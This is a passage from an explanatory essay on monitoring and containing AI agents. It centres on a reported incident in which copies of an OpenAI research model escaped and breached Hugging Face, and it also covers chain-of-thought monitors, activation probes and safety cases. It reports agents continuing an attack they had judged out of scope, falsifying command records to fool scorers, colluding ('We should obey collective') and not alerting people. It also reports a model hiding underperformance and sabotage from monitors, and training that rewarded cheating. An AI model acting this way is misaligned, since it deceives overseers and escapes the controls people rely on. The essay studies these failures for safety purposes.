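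The transcripts also contain evidence that agents identified the attack as off limits in their reasoning, but such objections rarely limited what they did. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A third asked the others for permission to email the owner of some private data, but dropped the idea when a fourth objected that this would manipulate a real person.

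Most of the deception targeted automatic checks. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what a command had done, though all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The investigators found little written reasoning about deceiving people. But people judge a model's capability by a scorer's results, so an agent that fooled the scorer could still have misled them.

The experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought is not always faithful, but here the investigators could at least compare it with thousands of messages and actions. The agents also made little effort to alter their chains of thought, even while they tried to alter other records. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models may never have learned to write them for a grader.

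The length of the transcripts was a bigger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully.

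The investigators also could not ask the main research model new questions, or rerun it with one thing changed, because OpenAI had deactivated it. In the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, several readers objected that OpenAI had limited the questions and could redact the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

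Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI investigated this itself by searching old chains of thought, and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the research model. In one case, OpenAI had told an agent to recreate a piece of software without looking at the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the training program rewarded the result. Each such reward made similar behaviour more likely.

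### Monitoring the chain of thought

If a chain of thought can explain an attack afterwards, it might also reveal one in progress. Developers now use a second model to read an agent's reasoning and actions and alert a person if something looks wrong. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Mikulik and colleagues called this method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile.

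After the incident, OpenAI extended such monitoring to training and testing of its most capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

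Monitoring a model's chain of thought is already becoming somewhat less reliable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to hide a plan. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without alerting the monitors, the model succeeded. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Hidden underperformance is a particular problem because developers use tests of ability to decide which safeguards a model needs.

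Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card (the developer's report on its safety tests) as saying that OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decline. OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in the text and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because Astra might misbehave less often or its misbehaviour might be harder to detect. If each model misbehaved ten times in a thousand tasks, and the monitor caught eight of Sol's cases but only four of Astra's, Astra would have half the flags but be no safer.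 OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the decline to continue. As rough indicators, they studied how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can control what it does write. Better initial training and some design changes increase the first ability. Training on text written by other models can increase the second, as can reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

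One such design, the looped Transformer, passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used it in Astra. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

A monitor can miss more violations when it reads the chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought.

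Nobody has explained this result, and OpenAI's system card does not say how many records were involved. Perhaps the monitor accepted a plausible excuse, much as GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agents whose transcripts it read. Closely related models may also share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought. In other experiments, the text did help monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were getting weaker in AISI's own tests.

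### Suspecting a test

Models sometimes write that they think they are being tested. In a November 2026 study described by Exame, OpenAI looked for such remarks from six models. Depending on the model, the remarks appeared in 57% to 83.7% of trials of one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions it examined with its coding agent, Codex.

These figures roughly show how much *q* could matter. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it wrote that it suspected a test, and normally otherwise, testers would need about 700 to 1,800 clean results from that test to learn as much as from 300 where it suspected nothing. The true number could be lower, because a model can suspect a test and still behave normally, or higher, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

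It is mildly reassuring that models sometimes suspect they are being tested during real use, because a model that often mistakes real work for a test can't reliably save its bad behaviour for real work. Developers could take advantage of this by making tests look more like ordinary use. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars in roughly this way, by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

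Tests can also miss problems that a model isn't hiding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff used it. Tests run before staff got access had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on them.

### Measuring activity inside the model

A model's internal activity might show that it suspects a test even when it writes nothing about it. For its September 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for patterns of activity connected with suspecting a test, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them. However, suppressing a pattern can disturb other things the model does, so the increase doesn't show exactly how the model would behave if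 it mistook a test for real use.

For routine monitoring, developers can use an activation probe, which is a much simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. Engineers record a layer's activity on examples labelled, say, "honest" and "deceptive", and fit a weighted sum

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b$$

that is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. Here each *h* is the activity of one unit and *b* is a constant. The monitor then raises an alert whenever *s* passes a threshold.

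A probe takes little compute to run, but it can learn a shortcut, as ALVINN did. If the deceptive examples all come from conversations in which someone told the model to lie, the probe may respond to the instruction and miss unprompted lies. To measure how often this happens, engineers would need reliably labeled examples of unprompted deception, which are hard to get.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes as the first layer of OpenAI's expanded system. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and people handle the most serious alerts. OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training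 reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The September result is more impressive than the July replay, because OpenAI had built the system with the July incident in mind. The agents had also announced their plans in July, so the replay is a weak test of whether the system would catch a model that did not disclose its plans. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed.

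### An employee can lie too

Employers face the same problem with people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994, and passed two polygraph tests in that time. A polygraph measures breathing, pulse and sweating, from which investigators infer a lie, much as engineers infer deception from a probe. Large bank deposits that Ames made soon after meeting a Soviet diplomat helped expose him.

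Organisations still fill sensitive posts because they have other checks, such as looking into a candidate's past and speaking to former employers. Most candidates also want much the same things as their colleagues, including avoiding prison, and one person can do only a limited amount in a day.

A new model has no track record of this kind. Its predecessor's record is some guide, but Astra came only months after Sol and differed from it in exactly the respect that matters for monitoring. The main assessment of a new model comes from the company that wants to sell it, though outside testers can add their own.

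Punishment is also a weaker deterrent for agents. In July some agents risked their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. One wrote, "We should obey collective." The law can punish a developer but not an agent, and punishment requires evidence of what happened. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

The largest difference comes from copying. A conspiracy of 700 employees would be very hard to keep secret. If each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody did would be

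$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. Copies of one model aren't independent in this way, because whatever makes one of them stay silent is likely to affect the others. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that even considered alerting a person, and none did. The refusal and the veto show that the copies did not all act alike, but these exceptions weren't enough to stop the attack. Some agents also saw no way to report it, and developers could fix that by giving them one, as many employers do with a confidential hotline.

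Copies also work fast and don't need sleep. After one agent shared a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds were using it within hours.

A developer can, however, inspect and rerun a model in ways that no employer could with a person. For example, it can run the same model through the same situation a thousand times, with and without a hint that the situation is a test. It can also record everything an agent does, and it can switch off every copy at once, as OpenAI did with its research model.

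### Whether containment is enough

Some of these advantages do not depend on understanding the model. A bank doesn't need to know whether a cashier is honest if the cashier can't open the vault alone. Similarly, a developer could assume that an agent may mislead, and so limit its access and check its actions. AISI's simulation gives this approach some support, since the monitor given only actions caught 81% of the violations. A developer who relied on actions would also lose less if chains of thought became unreadable.

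Containment is only as good as the developer's knowledge of the ways a model could escape, and in July agents found faults in the software that nobody at OpenAI had known about. OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models. It now keeps frontier models away from the live internet during training, and has teams of its own models try to escape.

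Sealing off an agent also limits its usefulness, because customers want agents that can send email, change code and spend money. As a model gains that access, the developer depends more on its good behaviour, and monitoring its actions may catch the problem too late if a single action does the damage.

The case for internal evidence is strongest here. If a safe model and a dangerous one would produce the same test results, more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them, but measurements of what happens inside them might. OpenAI itself says that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. But the tools are immature. When a probe detects no deception, that is good evidence of honesty only if the probe would have responded to real deception, and developers have few confirmed cases to try it on. If they also trained a model not to trigger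 the probes, they might get a model that deceives in a way the probes don't detect.

Since July, OpenAI has introduced safety cases, the kind of argument that Waymo prepares before it releases new software. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before public release. It has paused training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

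Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of these safety cases but predict in the same article that it will decline. For an agent that writes code in a sealed environment, strict limits and a record of its actions could make up for much of the loss. An agent with access to a hospital's live systems could not do its job under such strict limits. Its safety case would need better evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, which neither probes nor chains of thought can reliably supply at present.
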